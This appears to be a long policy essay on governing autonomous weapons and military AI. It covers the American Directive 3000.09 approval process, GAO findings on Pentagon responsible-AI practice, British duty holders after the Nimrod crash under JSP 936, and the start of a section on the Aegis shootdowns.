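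Speed and independent testing are easier to combine than the dispute over the office suggests. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds, and get continuous feedback from users. A military service could then field an early version for narrow uses and expand those uses as evidence came in. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. According to GAO's slides, it rejected the recommendation that the Navy require written agreements on how to collect users' feedback during testing. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the 13.

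## The American rule for approving autonomous weapons

An American military service may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before it can field an autonomous weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out when a service needs this approval and what the officials must check. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon last rewrote it in January 2023.

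In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but at the start of December there was no public report of a new version. The 2023 text apparently remains in force, although the Pentagon could have replaced it without an announcement.

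### Which weapons need approval

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require senior approval for semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator chooses the target and the weapon only finds and hits it. The directive also exempts weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle by shooting at incoming missiles or drones, if an operator supervises and can stop them. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment are exempt too. All other autonomous weapons need senior approval, including any that use lethal force against people.

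The exemption for defence makes sense, since no crew can deliberate over each missile in a salvo. But it would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, so the kind of weapon that killed three airmen in 2003 would not need the three officials' approval today. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, and the programme must record why it considers the weapon exempt.

Whether a weapon needs approval can depend on how it is used. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if a commander fires it at one particular radar and the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile will detect only that radar. The radar-hunting munition searches a whole area for any radar of certain types. It needs approval because the directive does not count a type of target, such as a model of tank, as a specific group that an operator has selected. Combatant commanders, who lead American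 forces in a region or for a worldwide task, must make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons now matters a great deal. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, US Central Command used the Maven targeting system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If people approve each target, the Pentagon can treat Maven as a decision aid, which puts it outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself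 a weapon system. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, recommends that the update tighten the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

CSIS has a good argument from the soldier's point of view, because an error in targeting software affects every weapon that fires at the targets it picks. But a very broad definition would bring many ordinary programs into a review designed for a few weapons, and officials would have less time for each.

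### Two approvals

A weapon that needs senior approval must get it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

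At the first approval there is little to test, so officials check the design and plans. The munition must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request operator input. Its design must account for the risk to anything that is not a target. The service also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

Before officials give the second approval, testers must have tried the munition in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Crews must have shown that they can use it with proper judgement. The service must also be ready to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

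The directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype, but does not count exercises or experiments. A service therefore cannot avoid the second approval by taking the rapid acquisition routes that the independent testing office barely oversees.

The directive calls for officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, but it gives no figure. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, because one failure in a thousand might be tolerable for a gun that defends a ship on the open sea but not for a munition used near an airport. So the officials decide what is acceptable case by case, and outsiders do not learn what they decided.

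If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. A legislative provision that the Emerging Technology Observatory summarises would require the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration.

Outsiders know very little about how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that the Pentagon would not tell the Associated Press whether it was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. The Pentagon has good reason to hide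 a weapon's weaknesses, but it could publish how many weapons it has approved, refused and exempted by waiver without helping an enemy much. Without those numbers, soldiers cannot tell whether approval is hard to get.

### What the rule asks of commanders and crews

The directive mainly requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Commanders exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. They must also use it in ways that fit its design, testing, training and approval, and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

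How much judgement is appropriate depends on the weapon and the place. Switching on a ship's gun may involve enough judgement if the only things nearby are incoming missiles. A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition should at least check whether there is an airport in the search area. The phrase is flexible enough to cover both cases, but its vagueness makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

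Officials sometimes promise more human control than the directive requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official who said that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. The same report describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. The two may differ because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future practice. The directive permits both arrangements, so soldiers can't rely on the official's statement as a rule.

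The directive is more specific about controls, which must clearly show trained operators what they need to do and what the system will do by itself, report the system's status, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Patriot controls of 2003 would probably not have met this standard, because an order to ready the launchers also fired one. The services must also certify that operators have been trained, and make sure that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, including what an enemy could do to it. If testers had found the munition's problem with airports, the air force would have to teach the munition's crews about it.

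### Ten offices, three approvals

The directive divides responsibility for reliability among many offices. The table turns the main duties of each into a question about the munition.

| Office | Reliability question it answers for | Approves the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Does the munition leave commanders enough judgement over the use of force? | Both times |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Do the developmental tests show an acceptable risk of failure? | Before development |
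| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Is it ready to field? If it skipped senior review, did the programme record why? | Before fielding |
| Chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | What must it do in combat, and can forces use it that way? | Vice chairman, both times |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Did it work in realistic tests, with an enemy interfering? | No |
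| General counsel | Have the lawyers resolved the significant legal issues? | No |
| Chief digital and AI officer | How should testers examine its AI? | No |
| Under secretary for personnel and readiness | What training policy should its crews follow? | No |
| The military service that owns it | Is it well designed and tested, and does it still work after changes? | No, submits the request |
| Combatant commander | Does this mission match what the testers tried and the officials approved? | No |

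Suppose the munition destroys an airport's radar because nobody had tested it near one. The service should have run the test, the research under secretary should have noticed the gap, the three officials should have asked about it before fielding, and the commander should have checked a map for nearby airports. Each can say that someone else was better placed to prevent the attack. At a hearing on military AI in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

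The requirement for three approvals helps because investigators can find out who gave them. But those officials have many other responsibilities and depend on evidence that others collected. Britain goes further by making named duty holders personally answerable for the risk to life.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each country chooses its own review procedure and need not publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development, a full one before fielding, and a review of modifications.

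The words "some or all circumstances" matter for autonomous weapons. A weapon that nobody could direct at a military target would be unlawful everywhere, but the munition might be lawful in a desert and unlawful beside an airport. Its reviewers need to know how often it attacks civilian radars and in what conditions, which they cannot learn from the treaty. They may approve it on condition that crews keep it away from airports. If a software update later makes it attack civilian radars more often, the legal opinion will rest on an outdated error rate, so somebody has to tell the lawyers about the change.

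### What old tests show about new software

Test results apply to only one version of the software, so a reviewer judging the next version has to know what changed and how testers checked it.

The Department of Defense directive requires further testing when a service changes a weapon after initial operational testing. Testers check that critical safety features have not degraded and look for new "operating states", such as an added search mode. A large change can require testing the whole system again. The weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it.

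Officials compare the modified weapon with the one they approved, so a service should not be able to avoid review by making many small changes, provided that somebody tracks their combined effect. Deciding when a change is large enough to require review is harder, because retraining a neural network on slightly different data can change its behaviour in ways its engineers did not expect.

Repeating every test after each update would be very expensive. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show a reliability of 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, so monthly updates would require 3,588 trials a year. Testers can save effort by running the old and new software on the same recorded radar signals. Let D be the probability that the new version fails where the old one succeeded. Then

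R(new) ≥ R(old) − D

If the testers find no such case in n independent recordings, they can say with 95 percent confidence that D is below about 3/n. With 3,000 recordings, that is 0.001. A munition that had already shown a reliability of 0.99 would now have shown at least 0.989. (Confidence in this figure is only 90 percent, because either of the two results behind it could be wrong one time in 20.)

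This method works only for recorded situations. It also works less well for a weapon in flight, because a new version may turn at a different moment, and turning changes the signals the munition receives.

Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update introduces a serious fault with probability c, and testers miss such a fault with probability m, the chance that at least one has got through after k updates is

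1 − (1 − cm)ᵏ

If one update in 20 introduces a serious fault and testers miss a fifth of these faults, the chance that at least one has got through is about 11 percent after 12 updates and 40 percent after 50. Later updates may repair some of these faults, so the chance that one remains is lower. Still, an approval from four years ago is weak evidence of the reliability of software that has changed every month since.

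The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. This lets them correct a dangerous fault soon after a crew reports it, but it can leave testers less time to check the correction.

Software that learns in service is even harder to review, because it may change between the last test and the next attack. Reviewers can, however, assess fixed limits on what it may do. For example, if a separate part of the software blocks attacks within twenty kilometres of an airport, and learning cannot change that part, tests of that part remain useful. The weapon would still need a reliable map and a reliable way to determine its position.

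### Whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's principles

GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rare outside view of how the Pentagon applies its AI principles. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which applies to office software as well as weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the acquisition and life of AI products, validation of requirements, cooperation with others, and the workforce. The tenet on warfighter trust calls for training, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback.

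GAO surveyed ten projects from the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported. Six officials said their teams had identified operational risks, and three did not know about monitoring after fielding. According to KJZZ, four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

The risks reported by six officials are the least worrying, since a competent team looks for risks and usually finds some. The misaligned requirements reported by four are a greater concern, because testers check for what is in the requirements. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring could not properly get an autonomous weapon through senior review, because the directive requires a monitoring system before fielding. But some projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or planning tools. Even if GAO had picked the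 ten at random, three such answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

GAO has firmer findings about the people who are supposed to help these projects. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times, and officials from four parts of the Pentagon said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. The Pentagon has agreed to clarify the council's duties and address the staffing shortage.

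Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a formal instruction. Autonomous weapons face a stricter rule, because the directive requires their AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for putting responsible AI into practice. But the Pentagon has not finished carrying out the strategy that officials have to judge these weapons against. In April 2026, 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were incomplete.

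### The Barrier Removal Board

In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth called it unacceptable that staff and committees take months or years to make decisions, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." The Pentagon's AI strategy from that month created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by statute.

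The Board therefore cannot waive the law that requires major programmes to complete operational tests before full production. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the Board's power might extend to its testing rules. However, the directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review, and only in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon should say which rule prevails, because a crew may want to know who decided that its weapon could skip a test.

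The essay in War on the Rocks agrees that the Pentagon needed to remove many of these barriers, but argues that it lacks the staff, computers and methods to evaluate AI that changes every few months, and that a waiver does not provide them. The Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell it AI. In Army evaluations as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved greatly since, but the essay says the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether it has.

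Hegseth is also speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November on a memo aimed at the long approval process. The Pentagon's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

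Much of this is sensible, since a second review of an unchanged weapon may reveal nothing new. But an official who refuses a request must explain why in writing and send the explanation to a central task force, while the announcement lists no similar requirement for approvals. Approval is therefore less work in difficult cases. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would remove that bias and take little time.

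### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team preparing it, Project Agincourt, aims to have it working by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create such a command himself, but that the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the team's memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

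The services currently decide which drones to develop and buy, and combatant commanders use what they are given. Project Agincourt would give commanders more say. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, argued in a letter of 19 October that forces in the Pacific and Europe need different mixes of drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in quantity.

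Combat performance is a good way to identify drones that hit their targets, but it does not reliably show whether a drone sometimes attacks civilians, because crews seldom see or report such attacks. West and Strasiser also have to decide what evidence a drone needs before its first combat mission.

Nothing in the public plans removes the three approvals that the directive requires before fielding. The larger change could be in testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with authority over operational tests, although Congress may not adopt it. The command would help choose drones, test them and train the people who use them, so problems that soldiers report could be fixed sooner. But the testers would also work under a commander who wants the drones soon. Many cheap drones fall below the cost at which the law requires oversight by the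 independent testing office. Unless the office chose to oversee them anyway, there might be nobody outside the command to check whether it had tested them enough.

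## Britain's named duty holders, from the Nimrod crash to military AI

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Although the Nimrod was a crewed patrol aircraft, its loss matters for autonomous weapons because the crew relied on a written argument that the aircraft was safe, which three organisations had let through without checking it properly. Britain responded by making named officers personally answerable for risks to life. The Ministry of Defence has since built its rules for military AI on that arrangement.

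### How three organisations missed a hot pipe

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, reviewed the Nimrod crash for the government and published his findings in October 2009. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he called the crash an accident waiting to happen, because leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe. In another speech, he said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it broke out in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

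Engineers had created the danger in three stages, according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. In about 1969 they fitted a duct for hot engine air, and in about 1979 they added a cooling unit that used this air. In about 1989 they installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which probably let fuel overflow near the duct.

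Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team in the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005, and the review concluded that proper care would have exposed the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

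BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The hot duct, listed as hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and, according to the review, deliberately did not disclose how much work was left. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and signed off on the work. The team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the hot duct "tolerable".

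Three organisations had therefore approved the safety case, but at most one had properly examined it. Like a matching label from a second Patriot battery, a second or third signature adds little if the signatory merely trusted the first.

Nobody pressed harder because almost everybody involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". A long record is weaker evidence than it seems. As an illustration, if the fleet had refuelled in flight 3,000 times without a fire, the chance of a fire could still have been as high as one in 1,000 each time, by the rule for clean records. The aircraft were also getting older, so their early flights were weak evidence about worn seals and ducts. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces part of Haddon-Cave's list of general problems with safety cases. People write them to confirm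 that an aircraft is safe, leave out the crews who fly it, and audit how the document was produced instead of what it contains.

### Ten people and a budget target

The review criticised ten individuals by name, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes. Three worked for BAE, three for the ministry's project team and two for QinetiQ. The other two, General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, had run the ministry's logistics organisation in succession. Neither had worked on the safety case.

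Haddon-Cave explains why he included them in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review. The logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. Meanwhile the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior officers who had overseen project teams. An internal report warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

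The project team's leader, George Baber, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the officers above him. Others described his job as "awesome". Haddon-Cave accepted that the cuts partly explained Baber's failures but did not think they excused them.

That seems fair for the failure to read a contractor's reports, since reading them required time but no special powers. It is harder to judge whether it was fair to the generals. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a campaigner's website, argues that the review wrongly blamed Cowan, because damaging cuts had begun by 1992. The site is partisan. If its dates are right, more people share the blame, but that does not clear those who presided over the later cuts.

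### The ladder of duty holders

In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. The Military Aviation Authority (2014) says it was created on 1 April 2010. It regulates military flying and has included an accident investigation branch. It is independent of the people who buy, fly and maintain aircraft, but not of the defence secretary, because it is part of the ministry. The government rejected a recommendation that the Authority authorise the release of aircraft into service. The armed services kept that decision, so the regulator does not have to judge its own approvals.

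The second part of the remedy was the duty holder, a named person who is personally answerable for the risk to life from operating a system. Atherton (2014), in slides on the Authority's work, quotes the aim of having senior operators "bear personal legal responsibility for the safe and airworthy operation of platforms." The lowest of the three levels is the delivery duty holder, typically the commander of an air station. The next is the operating duty holder, usually a two-star officer who commands a larger force, and the highest is the senior duty holder, normally the head of the service.

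Each duty holder must make sure that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who finds a risk can reduce it, accept it or pass it up to someone with more money and authority. If none of these is possible in time, the flying has to stop.

Suppose an air station trains with practice versions of the radar-hunting munition, which carry no explosive but are heavy enough to kill. The munition has twice turned towards the radar of a civilian airfield outside the range, and the safety crew brought it down both times. Engineers estimate that on one flight in 10,000 the crew would fail to stop it and it would kill four people. At 500 flights a year, that is an expected 0.2 deaths a year (500 × 4 ÷ 10,000).

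The station commander moves the flights to the far side of the range, which halves the risk to 0.1 deaths a year. She also wants a separate device that cuts the engine at the range boundary, but it costs £3 million and her budget can't cover it, so she passes the risk to the operating duty holder with her evidence and estimate.

He calculates that the device would remove 90 percent of the remaining risk and prevent 0.9 deaths over ten years, at a cost of about £3.3 million per death prevented. If the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million, the device costs more than its benefit is worth, but not grossly more, so he should buy it. Fitting it takes eight months. He can stop the practice flights until then, or formally accept the risk in the meantime, which is an expected 0.07 deaths. If crews need the training for an imminent deployment and he thinks the risk is too high for him to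 accept, he passes the decision to the head of the service. She can accept the risk with written reasons, cancel the flights or refer the decision to ministers.

Nobody did this for hazard H73. A project office rated the risk tolerable, but its members did not command the crews who could die in a fire if that rating was wrong. Under the newer arrangement, the officer who accepts a risk commands the people exposed to it and can stop them from flying.

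The chain of duty holders works only if information passes up it. The MAA External Audit Panel, which checked how the ministry carried out the recommendations, found that duty holders understood risk to life and that the concept seemed well established at their level. It was less established in smaller units, and the MAA still had to clarify how duty holders shared responsibilities with the organisations that provide them with engineering and advice. BAE, QinetiQ and the project team had failed in those supporting roles on Nimrod.

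### Who signs for military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the first part of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the ministry's rules for AI. It covers autonomous systems, target recognition and language models for personnel offices. The ministry has not released the second part, which contains detailed guidance, to the general public. It promised to review the rules at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

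Under JSP 936, an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Organisations must also name people responsible for the factors that contribute to that behaviour, such as the correctness of the system's training data. This is an attempt to address the problem of many hands in advance.

| Person or body | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Duty holder | The risk to life from operating the system |
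| Senior responsible owner of a project | Reporting medium- and high-risk AI to the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Whether the organisation has the people and procedures to follow JSP 936; accepting the risk when it takes over AI from another organisation |
| Organisation's executive board | A yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that others can audit |
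| Joint requirements and investment committees | Approving uses of AI with a major ethical risk |
| Second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant | Approving uses with a critical ethical risk, or exceptionally referring them to ministers |

Under JSP 936, organisations approve moderate and minor risks themselves. AI that helps to apply physical force gets special attention, but whether it needs top-level approval depends on its risk rating. Unlike the American rule, JSP 936 does not require a fixed group of senior officials to approve a defined class of autonomous weapons.

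Teams must give every use of AI a risk rating, and JSP 936 recommends basing the level of approval on the risk that remains if their safeguards "are in place and working as intended". For example, a drone might be a critical risk without a software boundary and a minor one with it. If the team follows this advice and is too confident in the boundary, it will rate the risk as minor and never send the drone to the senior officials who might have questioned the boundary. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when it rated the hot duct tolerable. If teams also rated the risk as though the main safeguard had failed, they would catch many such cases with little extra work.

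JSP 936 requires an AI system in service to come out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to stay out until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. But the rule does not specify who gives the order to withdraw it. Aircraft crews can look to the duty holder, but when several commands share targeting software, each might wait for another to act.

### What suppliers have to show

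A company that sells AI to the ministry must show that it is competent and provide evidence to match how much users will rely on its product. For software that affects safety, this includes showing that it has suitable people, processes and experience. If it builds on somebody else's software, it must argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in the result. Somebody must also document where all the training and test data came from, partly to make sure that no adversary has tampered with them.

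The ministry also requires separate data for training a model, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards. A separate team does the verification, but it would be truly independent only if it had collected its own recordings. JSP 936 asks for that only where possible, and if the team uses a supplier's recordings instead, they may all lack the same kind of civilian radar.

Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge its risk. That information should include the model's known errors and weaknesses, and the conditions engineers designed it for. If BAE had given the Nimrod project team a plain list of the hazards it had left open, the team would have found it much harder to sign off.

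However, JSP 936 uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for requirements. The ministry only recommends considering access to data and algorithms in contracts, so a team can buy a model and later find that it has no right to examine it. A team that cannot meet a requirement may tailor the rules after assessing the extra risk. The cover note describes much of the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state".

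The strictest passage, on assurance, bars the ministry from adopting AI when the risk is too great. That may be the case if developers cannot trace a requirement through a learned model, or if the model is too complex or unpredictable to check adequately. A duty holder can cite this rule when a supplier asks to be trusted without providing evidence.

### When the system changes after approval

JSP 936 requires testers to check an updated model's old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to do well. If people start using the model for a different purpose, the organisation must re-examine how the model is controlled and who answers for it. Changes that could alter a project's overall risk require a new ethical risk assessment. Approvals do not expire after a fixed period.

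A model that tested well can fail six months into service even without an update, as CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out. JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" but does not specify how often.

Some arithmetic shows why the rate matters. Suppose a weapon's failure rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, and its duty holder orders a review after two or more failures in 50 uses. With a failure rate of p, the chance of a review is

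1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

The chance of at least two failures in a period is about 9 percent before the weapon deteriorates and 72 percent afterward, so the duty holder would miss the change in more than a quarter of the periods after deterioration. If crews use the weapon ten times a month, each period lasts five months. Waiting for a third failure would cut false alarms to about 1 percent, but also the chance of noticing the deterioration to 46 percent. These figures assume that crews report every failure, which is unrealistic for attacks on the wrong radar.

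Counting failures in service is too slow for a rarely used weapon, so the duty holder needs regular trials against new recordings and a contract that obliges the supplier to help run them. CSIS says neither the monitoring rule nor Britain's newer, faster ways of buying equipment has yet been turned into concrete terms.

### The first year of Responsible AI Senior Officers

Most of the public evidence on how JSP 936 works comes from the Ministry of Defence itself. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers of 17 organisations, including the Army and the company that makes nuclear warheads. It describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the officers identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as a problem, and the ministry considers it the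 most significant one.

According to the same report, the officers do not test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for assuring or deploying individual systems. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical." The role of a Responsible AI Senior Officer is therefore much weaker than that of a duty holder. A soldier can infer from the Army having such an officer that somebody is looking after procedures, but still has to find out who accepted the risk of a particular drone.

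The organisations also reported inconsistent contract terms and warned that some of them lacked the maturity to act as "intelligent customers". Haddon-Cave had used nearly the same phrase when he criticised the Nimrod team for failing to question what BAE gave it. Buying in advice may not fill the gap quickly, because techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) describes limits on both the supply of and demand for AI assurance services. Money is another constraint, and the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) mention training and technical assurance among the costs of responsible AI.

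The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be true, but the organisations were describing their own work, and the published summary does not show how many systems were refused, restricted or withdrawn. An outside audit could start with those numbers. It could also take a few approved systems and ask each signatory what they had read before signing.

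### Scapegoats and the power to refuse

The main objection to naming a person is that the person may be unable to control the system. A station commander cannot inspect a neural network with millions of parameters, and she did not choose its training data or negotiate the contract. If the network learns in service, it may behave differently a month after she signs. When it kills somebody, investigators will find her name on a form and may overlook the company and the officials who cut the testing budget. On this view, naming her gives the public someone to blame without making anyone safer.

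Baber's complaint gives the objection some force. The ministry had left him with a huge job and removed the senior officers above him, yet Haddon-Cave named him in the review. But Haddon-Cave also named the two men who had run the logistics organisation, one of whom had left four years before the crash. An inquiry can trace responsibility to senior people if it examines budgets and staffing as well as signatures. This is easier if the officer at the bottom of the chain has recorded what she asked for and who turned her down.

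But an officer who must accept a weapon's risk before it enters service also has the power to withhold her acceptance until she gets better evidence. QinetiQ had such an opportunity in 2004 and failed to use it. An officer doesn't need to understand every parameter to notice that 40 percent of a contractor's hazards are still open.

She can also refuse to sign for more than she can control. JSP 936 requires safeguards that bound an AI system's behaviour, which can limit where it operates, for how long and what it may do. She might accept one version of the munition's software for six months, at least twenty kilometres from any airport, with learning switched off. The supplier would have to ask her again before switching learning on. The software can do less under these conditions, but she is responsible for limits she can understand and enforce.

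Refusing has a price, though. An officer who delays a weapon may annoy her superiors at once, while the accident she fears may never happen. Let p be the chance of a serious accident for which she would be blamed, B the cost to her of that blame, and F the cost of refusing. If she thinks only of her career, she will refuse when

pB > F

Suppose a duty holder serves a two-year posting, and a fault would cause a fatal accident once in 20 years on average. The chance of an accident during her posting is only about 10 percent. Unless being blamed would harm her ten times as much as refusing to sign, she has a selfish reason to sign and hope that the accident happens under her successor. Most officers also care about their crews, but a safety system shouldn't depend on officers being unusually brave.

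Harsher punishment would raise B, but it would also encourage officers to hide faults and to refuse useful weapons. Holding people responsible for their decisions after they change jobs raises p, and Haddon-Cave's treatment of the logistics chiefs shows this is possible. Reducing F is probably the safest course. The ministry could give officers engineers who do not work for the supplier, protect officers who refuse in good faith, and require any superior who overrules them to sign in their place. Haddon-Cave also recommended a "just culture", usually understood as one that treats honest mistakes differently from recklessness, so that people have less reason to conceal mistakes.

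An officer who has no access to the evidence, or no authority to stop the weapon, can only sign the form. The scapegoat objection is right about such cases, and the shortage of AI specialists makes them likely. The officer should then pass the risk upward. If nobody above her can judge it either, the weapon should stay out of service under the ministry's rule against AI that it cannot adequately assure.

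## Two shootdowns by Aegis warships, and the lawsuits against the makers

Two American captains using the Aegis combat system have shot down aircraft that they misidentified. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter, whose crew survived. The military excused the captain of the *Vincennes*, although Aegis had recorded accurate data, and blamed the captain of the *Gettysburg*, although important equipment was faulty. Relatives of the airliner's victims sued the companies that built Aegis, in one of the few attempts to hold a weapon's makers legally responsible for its reliability.

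### What Aegis automates

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. It follows many objects in the air at once, gives each a track number and shares the tracks with other ships automatically. When the crew orders a shot, it guides the missile. Crews can also set Aegis to fire by itself at tracks that meet criteria they choose, and in that mode it is an autonomous weapon. In both shootdowns, though, the captain decided to fire.

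The crew has to identify an aircraft from its course, speed, altitude, radar emissions and IFF reply, and from anything its pilot says over the radio. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote after the *Vincennes* shootdown that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. His review appears in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), along with the report of the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

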